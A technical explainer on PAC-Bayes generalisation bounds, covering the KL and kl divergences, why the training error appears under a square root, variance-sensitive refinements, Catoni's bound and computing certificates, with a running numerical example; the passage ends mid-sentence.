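# The square-root training-error term in PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds, and how variance-sensitive bounds reduce it

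## What a PAC-Bayes bound says and the quantities in it

A PAC-Bayes bound is an upper limit on a machine-learning model's error on new data, computed from the data that trained the model. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a term that goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work and covers guarantees that hold with high probability over the random choice of training examples. "Bayes" refers to two probability distributions over models, a prior and a posterior, which take their names from Bayesian statistics but play a different role here. These bounds need no separate test set, but they are usually looser than a test-set estimate. In the standard versions, much of the looseness comes from a single term that grows with the square root of the training error.

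### Risk, training error and the gap

A learner receives n independent examples Z_1, …, Z_n from one unknown distribution. In classification, each example is an input with its correct label. A predictor h turns inputs into predictions, and a loss function ℓ(h, Z) measures how badly h does on an example Z. The bounds require a bounded loss, which one can rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The usual choice in classification is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

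The risk L(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example, which for the 0-1 loss is the long-run error rate. The training error L_n(h) is the average loss on the n training examples. We can compute the training error in one pass over the data, but we can't compute the risk because the data distribution is unknown. A generalisation bound gives an upper limit on the gap L(h) − L_n(h).

If the user picks h before seeing any data, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities, bounds the gap by sqrt(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.012. This argument fails when h is chosen using the sample. Catoni (2007) points out in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* that the expected training error of such a predictor no longer equals its expected risk, since the choice depends on the same examples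 used to score it. Among many candidates, some will score well by luck, and a learner tends to pick those.

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) shows that, with M candidate predictors, replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(M/δ) makes the guarantee hold for all of them together. A million candidates raise the 0.012 to 0.029. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) restates a refinement from 1998 that allows the predictors to be treated unequally. The user gives each predictor h a weight π(h) in advance, with the weights summing to one, and ln(1/π(h)) replaces ln M in the bound for h. This term is small for predictors that looked promising beforehand and so received large weights.

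Neither version works for a neural network or any other model with continuous parameters. A single setting of the weights has probability zero under any smooth π, so its penalty in the bound is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by giving a guarantee for a distribution over predictors instead of a single predictor.

### Randomised predictors, priors and posteriors

Let ρ be a distribution over predictors. The associated randomised predictor, often called the Gibbs predictor, independently draws an h from ρ for each new input and returns h's answer. Seeger (2002) stresses this independence in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*. The risk L(ρ) is the average of L(h) over draws from ρ, and L_n(ρ) is the corresponding average of L_n(h).

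A typical ρ is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, so each prediction uses those weights plus a little fresh noise. *PAC-Bayes Un-Expected Bernstein Inequality* (Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj, 2019) used this construction with logistic regression and approximated L_n(ρ) by sampling weights and averaging the results.

A certificate for L(ρ) bounds the average risk of predictors drawn from ρ. It does not cover a single h drawn from ρ and then kept for good, which may be worse than average. It also does not apply directly to the majority vote of the predictors under ρ, which is closer to what people deploy. Seeger observes that the vote errs only where predictors with at least half the weight of ρ err, so its risk is at most 2L(ρ). A certificate of 0.15 for the Gibbs predictor therefore gives one of 0.30 for the vote, although in practice the vote often does better than the Gibbs predictor.

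The distribution π is the prior and ρ is the posterior. The user must choose π without using the data that enter the bound, but ρ may depend on all of them. The terms "prior" and "posterior" can mislead readers used to Bayesian statistics. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, describes the prior as an auxiliary device for obtaining the bound, with no assumption that it reflects anything real, and adds that the posterior with the smallest bound is typically not the one given by Bayes' rule. A bad prior makes the bound loose, but the guarantee holds whether or not the prior is true, as McAllester also points out.

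A prior that has seen the data does make it false. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips and no input ever occurs twice. A predictor that memorises 10,000 training examples and answers "heads" everywhere else has training error 0 and risk 1/2. If the user could put all of π on this predictor after the fact, then ρ and π would coincide, the complexity term would vanish, and the bound that appears below would certify a risk under 0.001. (Learning a prior from one part of the data and computing the bound on another is legitimate, and often pays.)

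### KL and kl

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(ρ‖π) = the average, over h drawn from ρ, of ln(ρ(h) / π(h)).

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree, and infinite when ρ puts mass where π puts none. Take a uniform prior over 1,000 predictors. A posterior with all its mass on one of them has KL = ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, the same value as in the finite case above. A posterior spread evenly over the best 100 has KL = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If those 100 predictors fit the data equally well, spreading out lowers the complexity without changing the training error. Seldin compares older bounds, which depend on the richness of the whole class of predictors, to a buffet where one pays at the door. KL instead depends on how far the chosen posterior is from the prior, like a bill for only the dishes taken.

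For Gaussians there is a closed formula. With mean w for the posterior, mean w₀ for the prior and the same covariance σ²I for both,

KL(ρ‖π) = ‖w − w₀‖² / (2σ²).

If the prior and posterior share a general covariance K, the KL is ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ K⁻¹ (w − w₀), because the determinant and trace terms in the full formula, which Seeger uses for Gaussian processes, cancel. Suppose training moves each of 1,000 weights by 0.1, so that the squared distance is 10. The KL is then 20 with σ = 0.5 and 2,000 with σ = 0.05. More noise lowers the KL but usually increases the number of mistakes on the training set, so choosing σ means trading one against the other.

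The lower-case kl is the same divergence between two biased coins, with probabilities of heads q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

In the bounds q is the training error and p the risk. A difference of 0.02 between them gives very different values depending on where it sits:

| training error q | risk p | kl(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.0008 |
| 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.0020 |
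| 0 | 0.02 | 0.0202 |

A predictor's errors on independent examples are like heads in a series of coin tosses. Seldin shows that if a coin has probability p of heads, the chance that n tosses show a fraction q of heads is at most e^(−n·kl(q‖p)). A predictor with a true error rate of 2% makes no mistakes on 1,000 examples about twice in a billion attempts, whereas one with a true error rate of 52% shows an error rate of 50% or less about one time in ten. A training error near zero is therefore much stronger evidence than one near 50% that the true error is close to the training error. The standard bounds depend on the training error through kl.

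Papers differ in the order of the divergence's arguments, so readers who combine formulas from several papers should check it. Mhammedi and colleagues print the standard bound with the risk first and the training error second. Read literally with the definition above, the divergence in their version is infinite whenever the training error is zero and the risk is not.

### What the guarantee promises

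The usual baseline is the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Fix a prior π and a confidence parameter δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

kl(L_n(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n.

The only unknown is L(ρ), and the largest value that the inequality allows is the certificate.

If the whole training set were drawn many times, the inequality would fail for some ρ on at most a fraction δ of the draws. On the rest it would hold for every ρ simultaneously, including one an optimiser finds by minimising the bound. A user may therefore try a thousand posteriors and report the best, with no correction for the search beyond that posterior's KL term. The prior cannot be chosen this way, and Seeger notes that any adjustable parameters in its covariance must be set in advance. A user who wants to compare ten priors can evaluate the bound for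 each at δ/10.

The randomness in the bound is in the training average, as Seldin explains for Hoeffding's inequality. Once the sample is drawn, L(ρ) is a fixed number and the inequality is either true or false, so the bound does not give a 95% probability that the risk of the resulting predictor lies below the certificate. The guarantee also no longer holds if new data come from a different distribution. A correct bound may still be too loose to be useful. For example, with a KL of 20,000 on 10,000 examples and a training error of 0.10, the certificate is about 0.92. Alquier observes that even with a good certificate, such as 0.12, we cannot tell from the bound whether a larger sample would improve it or whether 0.12 is the best this set of predictors can do.

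### Where the bounds came from

The idea of giving a Bayesian-style learner a PAC guarantee goes back to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*. Accounts differ on who proved the first PAC-Bayes bound proper. Alquier credits McAllester, while *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) credits Shawe-Taylor and colleagues with the first bounds, for the special case where some predictor makes no errors, and McAllester only with the name. McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, gave the weighted bound for countable classes and a theorem for posteriors formed by restricting the prior to a subset of predictors and rescaling it. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, extended the theory to arbitrary posteriors.

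Seeger simplified the proof and used the kl form for the 0-1 loss, which Seeger and John Langford had established the year before. This form is considerably tighter when the training error is small. Its logarithmic term was ln((n + 1)/δ). Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, reduced that term to ln(2√n/δ) for any loss between 0 and 1 and n of at least 8. Maurer called the gain unspectacular, but it looks larger in terms of confidence. At n = 10,000, a bound that had a failure probability of 1/100 in an earlier version has a failure probability below 1/10,000 in Maurer's.

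Catoni's 2007 monograph rebuilt PAC-Bayes theory with tools from statistical mechanics and added bounds that compare two predictors. Its advice that practitioners try the simplest bounds first is still good, because the more sophisticated ones have looser constants and are better only for large samples.

### The common template

For all their differences, these bounds look much alike. Mhammedi and colleagues show that, after slight loosening, the main ones fit a single form:

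L(ρ) − L_n(ρ) ≤ A · sqrt(R_n · (COMP + ε) / n) + B · (COMP + ε) / n.

Here A and B are constants, COMP is the complexity, usually KL(ρ‖π), and ε is a small term that grows only logarithmically in n and 1/δ. R_n is a quantity computed from the sample. In the loosened PAC-Bayes-kl bound, R_n is the training error L_n(ρ), with A = √2, B = 2 and ε = ln(2√n/δ).

With n = 10,000, KL = 100, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 0.10, COMP + ε is 108.3, the square-root term is 0.047, the second term is 0.022, and the certificate is 0.168. With a million examples and the same KL and training error, the square-root term falls to 0.0047 and the second term to 0.0002, so the square-root term makes up nearly all of the gap between the training error and the certificate.

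More data will not remove the factor R_n from that term. Training error stays above zero when the labels are noisy, when the model is too simple, or when the randomised predictor's own noise causes mistakes. Mhammedi and colleagues cite deep-network experiments with 150,000 examples in which L_n(ρ) was around 0.03. The square root of 0.03 is about 0.17, which leaves about a sixth of sqrt(COMP/n).

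R_n can be a quantity other than the training error. Tolstikhin and Seldin use the variance of the loss. Mhammedi and colleagues use V_n, the average squared difference between the posterior's losses and those of a reference predictor trained on other examples, which can be close to zero even when the training error is large. In the calculation with 10,000 examples, reducing R_n from 0.10 to 0.01 would cut the square-root term from 0.047 to 0.015. In exchange, the bound of Mhammedi and colleagues has an additional term of order 1/√n at worst, which does not contain the complexity and so does not grow with the size of the model.

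## Where the square root and the training error come from

The square root in the standard bounds comes from choosing the best value of a free parameter in the proof. The training error under the root is used in place of the variance of a coin flip, which is small when one side rarely comes up. The running example, which shows the sizes involved, is a classifier with n = 60,000 training examples, the 0-1 loss, a training error L_n(ρ) of 0.10, KL(ρ‖π) = 300 and δ = 0.05.

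### One fixed predictor

If a predictor h is chosen before the sample is seen, its training error is an average of n independent losses with mean L(h). A bound must limit how far this average can fall below L(h) by chance. Under the 0-1 loss, Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, bounds the probability of a gap of s or more by L(h)(1 − L(h))/(ns²). This is tolerable for one predictor but too weak for many. With 1,000 predictors of risk 0.10, n = 60,000 and a failure probability of 0.05/1,000 for each predictor, Chebyshev's inequality gives a gap of 0.17, and Hoeffding's gives 0.009.

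Hoeffding's inequality rests on an exponential moment: the average, over draws of the sample, of e^(λ(L(h) − L_n(h))) for some λ > 0. Large gaps weigh so heavily in this average that a modest value for it leaves them very little probability. The number of predictors then enters only through its logarithm. Because the examples are independent, the moment is also a product of n identical factors, one per example. Seldin proves a lemma of Hoeffding's that limits each factor to e^(λ²/(8n²)). With E_S for the average over samples, this gives

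E_S[e^(λ(L(h) − L_n(h)))] ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)).

The 8 in the exponent comes from bounding a variance. Under the 0-1 loss, the logarithm of each factor has value zero and slope zero at λ = 0. Its curvature is the variance of a coin flip, which is t(1 − t) for a coin with probability t of heads. This variance is at most 1/4, so the logarithm is at most ½ · ¼ · (λ/n)². Only a fair coin has a variance of 1/4, but the lemma uses that value for every predictor, even one that errs on 10% of examples and has a variance of 0.09.

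### From one predictor to every posterior

The next step extends this result from one predictor to all posteriors. It uses the change-of-measure inequality, which holds for any function f of the predictor and any distributions ρ and π:

E_ρ[f(h)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^(f(h))].

Alquier credits Donsker and Varadhan with the general result and Kullback with the case of finitely many predictors. To prove the result, we write f(h) as the sum of ln(ρ(h)/π(h)) and ln(e^(f(h)) · π(h)/ρ(h)), and average both over ρ. The average of the first logarithm is the KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the second is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(f(h)) · π(h)/ρ(h) over ρ. The weight π(h)/ρ(h) turns that average over ρ into the average of e^(f(h)) over π.

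The inequality is easy to check for a single predictor. Let π be uniform over M predictors and let ρ put all its mass on one of them, h*. Then KL(ρ‖π) = ln M, and the right-hand side simplifies to the logarithm of the sum of e^(f(h)) over all M predictors. Every term in that sum is positive and one of them is e^(f(h*)), so the logarithm is at least f(h*), which is the left-hand side. The general inequality extends this to averages over predictors and to infinite sets of them. It becomes an equality when ρ(h) is proportional to π(h)e^(f(h)), so no term smaller than KL(ρ‖π) would make the inequality hold for every f.

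Now set f(h) = λ(L(h) − L_n(h)). The last term of the inequality is then ln Z, where

Z = E_π[e^(λ(L(h) − L_n(h)))].

For a given sample, Z is one number, and ρ plays no part in it. To find its average over samples, exchange the order of the two averages, which is legitimate because π does not depend on the sample. The bound for one fixed predictor then applies to every h, and E_S[Z] ≤ e^(λ²/(8n)). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds its mean by a factor of 1/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

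L(ρ) ≤ L_n(ρ) + λ/(8n) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/λ.

The only probabilistic step in this argument is bounding Z. Once Z is below its limit, the bound follows by algebra for all posteriors, so searching over posteriors adds no penalty beyond the KL term. The proof fails if the prior depends on the data, because the average over the prior and the average over samples can then no longer be swapped.

### The free parameter and the root

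Raising λ increases the term λ/(8n) and shrinks the complexity term. Any trade-off of this kind leads to a square root. For positive a and b,

aλ + b/λ = 2·sqrt(ab) + (sqrt(aλ) − sqrt(b/λ))²,

so the smallest value is 2·sqrt(ab), at λ = sqrt(b/a), where the two terms are equal. With a = 1/(8n) and b = KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ), the bound becomes

L(ρ) ≤ L_n(ρ) + sqrt((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

In the running example b is 303 and the best λ is about 12,060. Each term is then 0.025, for a total gap of 0.050. Halving or doubling λ raises the gap to 0.063. (Alquier's worked example for finitely many predictors prints the best λ with the logarithm in the denominator. It belongs in the numerator, and the printed version would give λ ≈ 40 here and a bound far above 1.)

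The proof needs λ to be fixed in advance, but the best λ depends on KL(ρ‖π), and hence on the sample. Alquier therefore proves the bound for a grid of values, splitting δ among them, and then uses the best one. The powers of e between 1 and 60,000 make a grid of 12 values. Splitting δ adds only ln 12 ≈ 2.5 to the 303, but the best λ in the grid is 8,103, and the gap becomes 0.055.

A better estimate of the noise would reduce the coefficient a. The 1/8 in it is half of 1/4, the variance of a fair coin. If we could replace that 1/4 with the true variance σ², the gap would be about sqrt(2σ²(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n), plus smaller terms. With σ² = 0.09, the square-root term is 0.030 instead of 0.050.

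### The PAC-Bayes-kl bound

A bound based on the kl divergence accounts for the error rate without requiring the variance to be known. This approach uses f(h) = n·kl(L_n(h)‖L(h)) instead of λ(L(h) − L_n(h)) and bounds the exponential moment of f(h).

Under the 0-1 loss, the number of training errors k has n + 1 possible values. As with the coin tosses earlier, the probability of exactly k errors is at most e^(−n·kl(k/n‖L(h))). Each value of k therefore contributes at most e^(−n·kl) · e^(n·kl) = 1 to the average of e^(n·kl(L_n(h)‖L(h))), so the average is at most n + 1. Maurer bounds the same sum more tightly, using Stirling's formula for the factorials, and gets 2√n for n ≥ 8. The exact average is the same for every risk strictly between 0 and 1 and is at least √n, so Maurer's bound can be improved by at most a factor of 2.

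For losses between 0 and 1, Maurer replaces each loss with a coin flip of the same mean, which never decreases the moment. The bound stays valid but loses information about the variance. A loss that always equals 0.1 has no variance, but the bound treats it like a coin that comes up heads 10% of the time.

The rest of the proof is a chain of three inequalities:

n·kl(L_n(ρ)‖L(ρ)) ≤ E_ρ[n·kl(L_n(h)‖L(h))] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[e^(n·kl(L_n(h)‖L(h)))] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ).

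The first inequality holds because kl is convex, so the divergence between two averages is at most the average divergence. The second follows from the change of measure. The third holds with probability at least 1 − δ, by Markov's inequality and the exchange of averages used above. Dividing by n gives the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, which has no λ to choose.

Maurer calls Markov's inequality the loosest step in the proof, and nobody has settled whether the bound needs the 2√n. Seldin notes that it is unnecessary for one predictor fixed in advance, where a direct argument gives kl(L_n(h)‖L(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, but that argument does not combine with the change of measure. *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) makes the same comparison for a posterior on a single predictor, where the PAC-Bayes-kl bound exceeds the older weighted bound for countable classes by exactly the ln(2√n)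 term. The paper poses removing this term as an open question. Catoni's bound has no such term, but it needs a parameter fixed in advance.

In the running example, the term contributes only 6.2 to a total of 309.2, and dropping it would lower the certificate from 0.1332 to 0.1328. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) considers a general theorem in which other convex functions of the training error and the risk can replace kl. Nobody has shown that the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is valid without its 2√n, but in expectation this smaller version is at least as small as every bound from that theorem. Replacing kl with another such function would therefore lower the certificate very little here. A much smaller certificate must come from a smaller KL or from measuring something other than the training error.

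### Why the training error is under the root

As before, q is the training error and p is the risk. We write c for the complexity per example, (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n, so the bound is kl(q‖p) ≤ c. In the running example, c is 0.00515. We want to know how far p can exceed q.

The derivative of kl(q‖p) with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), and kl(q‖p) is zero at p = q. Therefore

kl(q‖p) = ∫ (t − q) / (t(1 − t)) dt, with t running from q to p.

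The denominator is again the variance of a coin flip. Where this variance is small, kl grows quickly as p moves away from q, so a given c allows only a small gap between them. Replacing the variance with something larger makes the integral smaller, which gives simple lower bounds on kl.

With t(1 − t) ≤ 1/4, the integral is at least 2(p − q)². This is Pinsker's inequality for coin flips, and it turns the bound into

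p ≤ q + sqrt(c/2).

The result is again the Hoeffding form, except for the 2√n. The training error no longer appears under the square root because 1/4 replaced the variance. In the running example, the certificate is 0.151.

For a rare event the variance t(1 − t) is close to t, and it is never more than t. Since t is at most p in the integral, kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p), which is the refined Pinsker inequality. It gives

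p − q ≤ sqrt(2pc).

So the risk is the first thing to appear under the root. Because p is unknown, one more step is needed to put the training error there. Let g = p − q. Squaring gives g² ≤ 2qc + 2gc, and solving this quadratic gives g ≤ c + sqrt(c² + 2qc). The square root of a sum is at most the sum of the square roots, so

p ≤ q + sqrt(2qc) + 2c.

This is the loosened PAC-Bayes-kl bound, with A = √2 and B = 2 in the common template. In the running example, the square-root term is 0.032 and the last term is 0.010, so the certificate is 0.142. The formula in Alquier's tutorial has 2n in the denominators where it should have n. As printed, it gives 0.128, which is too small because a loosened bound can't be below the exact kl certificate, which is 0.133.

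García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates for neural networks*, prove two sharper closed forms. The first shows that a single c is enough: p ≤ q + sqrt(2qc) + c. The second keeps more of the variance. For t between q and p, t is at most p and 1 − t is at most 1 − q, so kl(q‖p) ≥ (p − q)²/(2p(1 − q)). Solving for p as before, with c' = (1 − q)c, gives p ≤ q + c' + sqrt(2qc' + c'²). The leading term under that root is 2q(1 − q)c, which contains q(1 − q), the full variance of a coin with bias q.

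With c at its value in the running example, the forms compare as follows at three training errors:

| upper limit on the risk | q = 0 | q = 0.10 | q = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker: q + sqrt(c/2) | 0.051 | 0.151 | 0.551 |
| Refined Pinsker, loosened: q + sqrt(2qc) + 2c | 0.010 | 0.142 | 0.582 |
| With a single c: q + sqrt(2qc) + c | 0.005 | 0.137 | 0.577 |
| With 1 − q under the root | 0.010 | 0.135 | 0.553 |
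| Exact kl, solved numerically | 0.005 | 0.133 | 0.551 |

At a training error of 0.50 the coin is fair, and Pinsker's form loses almost no tightness. The forms with 2qc under the root do badly there because they use 0.50 as the variance, which is actually 0.25. The refined Pinsker inequality improves on Pinsker's only when the risk is below 1/4. The loosening to 2c weakens the bound a little more, so at this c the second-row form is better than Pinsker's only for training errors below about 0.16. García-Pérez and colleagues found that, of the closed forms they compared, Pinsker's is the tightest over the largest area of their map of training errors and complexities, although other authors had described the second-row form as simply better.

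The exact bound leaves a gap of 0.033 at a training error of 0.10 and only 0.005 at zero. The sample size, KL and confidence are the same in both cases, so the training error accounts for about 0.028 of the larger gap. The kl inequality also gives a lower limit on the risk, which is 0.072 at a training error of 0.10. The lower limit is closer to 0.10 than the upper one is, because a coin with a smaller bias has a smaller variance.

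### How much of the term is real

Part of the gap is sampling noise. The training error of one fixed predictor with risk L has a standard deviation of sqrt(L(1 − L)/n), which is 0.0012 for L = 0.10 and n = 60,000. No proof technique can remove this uncertainty if the 60,000 losses are the only evidence, but it is small compared with a gap of 0.033.

The rest of the gap comes from the KL. With the variance q(1 − q) in place of q, the square-root term is a product:

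sqrt(2q(1 − q)c) = sqrt(q(1 − q)/n) · sqrt(2(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))).

The left factor is the noise of a single predictor, and the right factor, which multiplies it, is about 25 in the running example. In some cases a learner's training error really does fall that far below its true error, so the large multiplier is not necessarily a weakness of the proof.

Suppose M predictors all have the same risk L and make their mistakes independently of one another. There is nothing to learn, because no predictor is better than any other. A learner that picks the lowest training error will still find one that looks better than L. For q below L, the coin-toss limit e^(−n·kl(q‖L)) again applies to the chance that a given predictor has a training error of q or less, and Seldin shows that it is too large by a factor of at most n + 1. Among M predictors, roughly M · e^(−n·kl(q‖L)) should therefore do as well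 as q. This number falls to about one when

kl(q‖L) ≈ ln M / n.

The lowest training error lies near that q. For a small gap, the integral above is close to (L − q)²/(2L(1 − L)), so the winner's training error understates its risk by about

L − q ≈ sqrt(2L(1 − L) · ln M / n).

With a uniform prior and all of the posterior's mass on the predictor with the lowest training error, KL is again ln M. The PAC-Bayes bound then gives, with the right constant, the amount by which that predictor's training error understates its true error. *Tight Bounds on the Binomial CDF, and the Minimum of i.i.d Binomials* (2025) proves matching upper and lower bounds for the best of many independent predictors and shows that the upper one is a special case of the PAC-Bayes bound.

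The approximation is somewhat too large when M is small. With 1,000 predictors of risk 0.10 and n = 60,000, it gives an optimism of 0.0046, while the expected value is about 0.0040. The approximation improves as M grows. A KL of 300 corresponds to e^300, or about 10^130, predictors. If each had a risk of 0.132, the best would have a training error of about 0.10. A user who knew only that n = 60,000, L_n = 0.10 and KL = 300 could not rule this case out, so no valid bound that uses only these numbers and δ can go much below 0.132 in the running example. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound already gives 0.133.

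KL also measures selection when the posterior ρ is spread over several predictors. Suppose a learner takes a large set of equally good, independent predictors, keeps the tenth with the lowest training error, and spreads ρ evenly over those. Then KL = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The approximation gives an average optimism of 0.0026, and the true value is about 0.0021. Choosing a single winner from 1,000 gives three times the KL and almost twice the optimism.

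### When the KL need not multiply the noise

The best-of-M example shows that KL must sometimes multiply the noise, but a large KL does not always mean that the learner has exploited chance. Suppose a user fixes a posterior ρ before seeing any data and evaluates it with a badly chosen prior π, so that KL(ρ‖π) = 300. The training error is off by only about 0.001, but the bound still leaves a gap of 0.033 because KL measures how far ρ is from π, regardless of why they differ.

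*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) draws this distinction more generally, for an analyst who computes many estimates and reports one. It bounds the bias of the reported estimate using the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the values of the estimates, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. If the choice is independent of the noise, for example because the analyst explores one part of the data and computes the estimate on a separate part, the mutual information is zero and there is no selection bias, however many candidates the analyst considered. If the analyst always reports the largest of M independent Gaussian estimates with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the bias is close to σ·sqrt(2 ln M) for large M, the same as in the earlier best-of-M formula.

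A certificate can't use this mutual information directly, since it depends on the unknown data distribution, whereas the user can compute KL(ρ‖π). Other computable measures may be better. *Better-than-KL PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2024) uses a different divergence to prove a bound that is never worse than existing KL-based bounds and, in some cases, is smaller by more than a constant factor. This is compatible with the best-of-M example, where any valid bound must allow for an optimism of about sqrt(2L(1 − L) ln M / n). Gains are possible where KL overestimates the effect of selection.

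The assumption that the predictors err independently is just as important. The upper limit in *Tight Bounds on the Binomial CDF, and the Minimum of i.i.d Binomials* holds without it, but the matching lower limit is for independent predictors. If the M predictors make nearly the same mistakes, their training errors rise and fall together, so choosing the lowest makes almost no difference, even though ln M is unchanged.

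## Computing the standard bound: inverting the kl and Catoni's parameter

A PAC-Bayes-kl certificate is the largest risk p for which kl(L_n(ρ)‖p) ≤ c, where c = (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ))/n as before. The divergence KL(ρ‖π) usually has a formula, but the training error L_n(ρ) often has to be estimated, and the certificate must allow for the error of that estimate. A short numerical search then finds p. The running example keeps n = 60,000, L_n(ρ) = 0.10, KL(ρ‖π) = 300 and δ = 0.05.

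### Estimating the training error

L_n(ρ) averages over every predictor that ρ could produce. For a linear classifier with Gaussian weights, this average can be computed exactly and quickly because the classifier's score on an input is a one-dimensional Gaussian. The chance of a wrong sign is therefore a normal tail probability, and L_n(ρ) is the mean of n such probabilities. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* uses this calculation for classifiers that are linear in learned features.

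Neural networks offer no such formula. The usual remedy is to draw N predictors from ρ, score each on the whole training set and average the scores. That average, written L̂ here, can fall below L_n(ρ) by luck, so it can't simply go into the bound. But the N scores are independent numbers between 0 and 1 with mean L_n(ρ), so the kl inequality for one fixed predictor applies to them, with draws in place of examples. Write kl⁻¹(q|c) for the largest p with kl(q‖p) ≤ c. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

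L_n(ρ) ≤ kl⁻¹(L̂ | ln(1/δ′)/N).

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, have ln(2/δ′) here, but the inequality that Seldin gives for a single predictor needs only ln(1/δ′). Since kl⁻¹ increases with its first argument, one inversion can go inside the other, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) does:

L(ρ) ≤ kl⁻¹( kl⁻¹(L̂ | ln(1/δ′)/N) | c ).

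This fails with probability at most δ + δ′. The draws must be fresh, because the optimiser may have fitted ρ to the draws it used in training.

The inner correction is surprisingly expensive. Suppose L̂ = 0.10 in the running example, and split the failure probability of 0.05 into 0.04 for the PAC-Bayes bound and 0.01 for the sampling:

| predictors drawn | upper limit on L_n(ρ) | certificate |
|---|---|---|
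| 100 | 0.214 | 0.258 |
| 1,000 | 0.131 | 0.168 |
| 10,000 | 0.109 | 0.144 |
| 100,000 | 0.103 | 0.136 |
| no sampling error | 0.100 | 0.133 |

With 1,000 draws, the sampling correction is about as large as the whole PAC-Bayes gap. The inequality allows for scores that are each either 0 or 1, whereas the training errors of predictors from one posterior usually lie close together. Drawing a new predictor for every training example makes the correction much smaller, because one pass then gives 60,000 independent losses whose average has mean L_n(ρ). Hoeffding's original inequality does not require the losses to have equal means, so the correction above applies with N = 60,000, and the certificate is 0.137. This takes as many predictions as scoring a single draw on the full training set, although drawing new weights for each example can be slow in a large network.

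### Computing KL and inverting the kl

The formula given earlier for Gaussians assumed equal covariances. In practice the posterior often has its own noise level for each weight. With prior variance σ², posterior variances s_j² and a shift of d_j in weight j,

KL(ρ‖π) = ½ Σ_j [ d_j²/σ² + s_j²/σ² − 1 + ln(σ²/s_j²) ].

If 1,000 weights again each move by 0.1, with σ = 0.5, the KL is 20 when the posterior noise s_j is also 0.5. Halving s_j to 0.25 adds 318, so the choice of posterior noise affects the KL far more here than the distance the weights moved.

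Bisection can invert the kl because kl(q‖p) increases as p moves from q to 1. It starts with the interval from q to 1 and computes kl at the midpoint. If the value exceeds c, the midpoint becomes the new upper end; otherwise it becomes the lower end. In the running example c = 0.00515, and the first four midpoints, 0.55, 0.325, 0.2125 and 0.156, are all too high. The fifth, 0.128, gives kl = 0.0038 and is too low. Twenty steps narrow the interval to less than a millionth, around 0.1332. The program should return the upper end, so that rounding never makes the certificate too small. It also needs the convention 0 · ln 0 = 0. At zero training error no search is necessary, because the answer is 1 − e^(−c). Dziugaite and Roy use Newton's method, which takes fewer steps, but both methods take negligible time.

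### Catoni's bound

Catoni's bound has an explicit formula and needs no inversion. Fix a number C > 0 before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior ρ satisfies

L(ρ) ≤ [1 − exp(−C·L_n(ρ) − (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/n)] / (1 − e^(−C)).

The derivation follows the same route as the proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound, with another function in the change-of-measure inequality. Under the 0-1 loss, one example contributes e^(−C) with probability L(h) and 1 otherwise, so the average of e^(−C·n·L_n(h)) over samples is exactly (1 − L(h)(1 − e^(−C)))^n. Now take

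f(h) = n · [−ln(1 − L(h)(1 − e^(−C))) − C·L_n(h)].

The exponential moment of f is exactly 1 for the zero-one loss and at most 1 for other losses between 0 and 1. Markov's inequality therefore gives ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2√n/δ). The first term of f is convex in L(h), so replacing L(h) with its average L(ρ) cannot increase the left-hand side. Solving for L(ρ) then gives the bound.

Everything now depends on C. The last column of the table keeps the training error at 0.10 and lets n grow without limit while KL stays fixed:

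| C | certificate, n = 60,000 | limit for unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.102 |
| 0.16 | 0.141 | 0.107 |
| 0.32 | 0.133 | 0.115 |
| 0.64 | 0.141 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.151 |

A small C magnifies the complexity term, while a large C inflates the training error, and more data does not remove that inflation. With C = 1 and a training error of 0.10, for example, the certificate is at least 0.15 at any sample size. A good C therefore has to shrink as the sample grows.

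A simpler, slightly looser version makes the trade-off visible. Since 1 − e^(−x) ≤ x,

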